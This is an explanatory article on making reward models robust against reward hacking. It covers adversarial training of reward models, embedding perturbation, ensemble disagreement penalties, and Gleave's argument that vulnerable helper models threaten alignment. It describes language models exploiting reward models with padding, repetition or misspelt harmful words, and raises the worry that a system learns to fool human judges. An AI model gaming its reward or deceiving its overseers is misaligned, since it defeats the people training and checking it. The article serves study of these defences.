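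Both methods infer an answer's quality from how it was generated. Pathmanathan and Huang checked these inferences with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, and recommend human labels where a developer can afford them. They tested the retrained reward models on answers altered with padding, capital letters, repetition or misspelt harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the retrained models' ranking accuracy less than that of ordinary reward models or RRM, and accuracy on unaltered answers stayed about the same.

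### What the new comparisons do to the slope

Training on exploits corrects the score where an optimiser goes, which can be a very efficient use of data. In the example of a design with 60 numbers, the surrogate has one correct slope of 1 and 59 arbitrary slopes, which form a vector $s$. Suppose true quality doesn't depend on those 59 numbers. Ascent moves the design in the direction $(1, s)$. If the engineer measures the resulting design and refits the surrogate from the same initial weights, the new slopes $s'$ must satisfy

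$$1 + s'\cdot s = 1.$$

Gradient descent on these data can only rescale $s$, so $s' = 0$ and a single measurement removes all 59 errors. On average, a measurement in a random direction would remove only 1/59 of their total squared size.

A neural network's gradient varies across inputs, so no single correction can fix it everywhere. A comparison also shows only which of two answers is better, not by how much, and training on it can push the score too far in the other direction.

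Training a reward model on correctly labelled exploits can make its score steeper as well as more accurate. Suppose a good answer and an exploit lie 0.1 apart in embedding space and start with the same score. For the Bradley–Terry model to predict that people will prefer the good answer 95% of the time, the two scores must differ by 2.94. The score's Lipschitz constant, which is its maximum slope, must then be at least 29.

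Bukharin and colleagues measured neither the Lipschitz constant nor the input gradient. The closest measure in REFORM's evaluation is the loss of accuracy after small changes to the text, which is weak evidence of the gradient's direction. All of Adv-RM's training experiments used policy gradients, so they don't show whether the repaired reward model would work better with a method that differentiates it.

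A more direct way to limit the slope is to perturb the reward model's inputs during training, as robust image classifiers do. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, shift the token embeddings a short distance ε in the direction that increases the loss, and train on both the original and the shifted versions. If $p$ is the predicted probability of the human's choice and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, this adds roughly

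$$\epsilon\,(1-p)\,\|\nabla\Delta\|$$

to the loss, where the gradient is with respect to the embeddings. The penalty discourages steep scores near real text, mostly for pairs that the reward model finds difficult.

Tamber and colleagues also trained on typing errors, gradient-guided token swaps and inserted sentences. They found that training against one kind of attack often gave poor protection against others, but that combining them gave strong robustness and improved accuracy. They left out the paraphrase training that Wu and colleagues had proposed because it added little. They report that the combined method led to less reward hacking and better-aligned language models.

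Their tests search through 256 candidate edits per step for up to 512 steps, because they found that weaker searches can make a reward model look more robust than it is. They point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test Adv-RM's reward models against standard attacks. The failure of Adv-RM's own attack after two rounds is therefore limited evidence that these models are robust.

### Penalising disagreement

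An alternative that takes less computation is to leave the reward models as they are and penalise disagreement between them while training the language model. The developer trains several reward models and subtracts a multiple of the variance of their scores from the average score. Based on the GPU times that Bukharin and colleagues report, two extra reward models would add 64 hours to a conventional run, compared with 448 for Adv-RM. Scoring every answer several times takes further computation, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that even ensembles trained with small low-rank corrections need extra memory and computation.

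*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that an ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, penalising disagreement among the reward models or using their lowest score reduced reward hacking, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model trained on the ensemble's average score alone still exploited that score heavily. Penalising disagreement stopped this in the paper's summarisation task. The penalty also lowered the proxy reward, possibly because it discourages unfamiliar answers, whether good or bad.

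The penalty only detects errors that the reward models don't share. Suppose reward model $i$ gives an answer the score $r_i = u + b + e_i$, where $u$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error common to all the models and $e_i$ is its own error. Then

$$\bar r = u + b + \bar e, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r_i) = \mathrm{Var}(e_i).$$

The variance doesn't depend on $b$, the error the reward models share. If three reward models score an exploit 4, 1 and 1, the average is 2 and the variance is 2, so subtracting the variance leaves 0. If all three score it 4, the variance is 0 and the exploit keeps its full score. Similarly, averaging four reward models halves the typical size of independent errors in the input gradient but doesn't reduce the shared error.

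Errors common to many reward models seem to be widespread, since the five that Fein and colleagues tested shared several biases. Adv-RM's attacker looks for answers on which reward models disagree, so it may miss bad answers that every reward model overrates, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

They also question whether penalising disagreement between reward models helps with ordinary answers. In their synthetic setting, disagreement had a correlation with the true reward of −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the attacker's, so a penalty would mostly add noise until the language model moved off-distribution. The stronger correlation may mainly show that the other reward model was right about the attacker's answers, because the target model scored both sets of answers about equally.

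### Whether reward models need to be robust

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave for the research non-profit FAR.AI, argues that vulnerable reward models are a serious problem for alignment. Many plans for making an AI system safe rely on helper models to train or check it. Reward models are especially exposed helpers because training rewards the main system for any answer they overrate. Even simple optimisation algorithms can find inputs that fool much more complex networks.

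The essay uses the game of Go to show that high ability doesn't guarantee robustness. An adversary trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, beat it in 97% of games. A later version of the adversary won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions. Gleave gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve the robustness problem before AI transforms the world, and a 35% chance that they never will.

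He accepts that people can correct a reward model during training, but worries that the main system may find exploits faster than they can respond, or learn to fool the people too. Adversarial training can also hide a model's weaknesses. Some image classifiers trained this way became robust only very close to their training images. This defeated attacks that follow the gradient, but the classifiers remained vulnerable to examples made with another network. A small slope near the data is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is robust.

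Critics of this argument reply that a reward model only has to be accurate enough about the answers the language model currently gives. If the language model finds an exploit, people will mark it down when they judge the next batch of answers, and the updated reward model will stop rewarding it. On this view, poor robustness mostly means developers need human feedback more often. Larger models seem to need less feedback to learn a preference, developers have a commercial reason to fix visible failures, and a KL penalty limits how far the language model can move between corrections.

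This approach could still need a very large amount of data. Suppose an exploit can combine any of 20 quirks. Twenty corrections are enough if correcting each quirk also fixes every combination of them, but over a million are needed if each combination needs its own correction. The reply also depends on people being able to recognise exploits, which becomes less likely as answers get too complex for them to judge. A language model may also keep some of the bad behaviour it learned before the correction, although a developer could avoid this by going back to an earlier checkpoint each time.

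Adv-RM resembles that last procedure, but it replaces the human judges with another reward model, and the developer discards the attacker. Its results partly support the critics, since two rounds and about 1,000 comparisons made later training last much longer, though hacking still seems to return eventually. Tamber and colleagues found that protection against one attack often fails to transfer to others, which suggests that corrections don't always generalise well. Gleave expected robustness to reduce accuracy, but Adv-RM, REFORM and the combined training showed no obvious reduction.

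The two sides disagree about how much human feedback a robust reward model saves, but none of these experiments measures this. A direct test would train one language model against an ordinary reward model and another against a robust one, collect human judgements throughout, and count how many judgements each reward model needs for its language model to reach the same quality.

The answer probably also depends on the optimiser. DRaFT raised an image generator's aesthetic score so quickly that people would have had to correct the reward model every few dozen updates. An engineer optimising designs against a fixed dataset gets no new measurements. The critics' reply therefore doesn't apply, and the surrogate has to be accurate for any design the search reaches.
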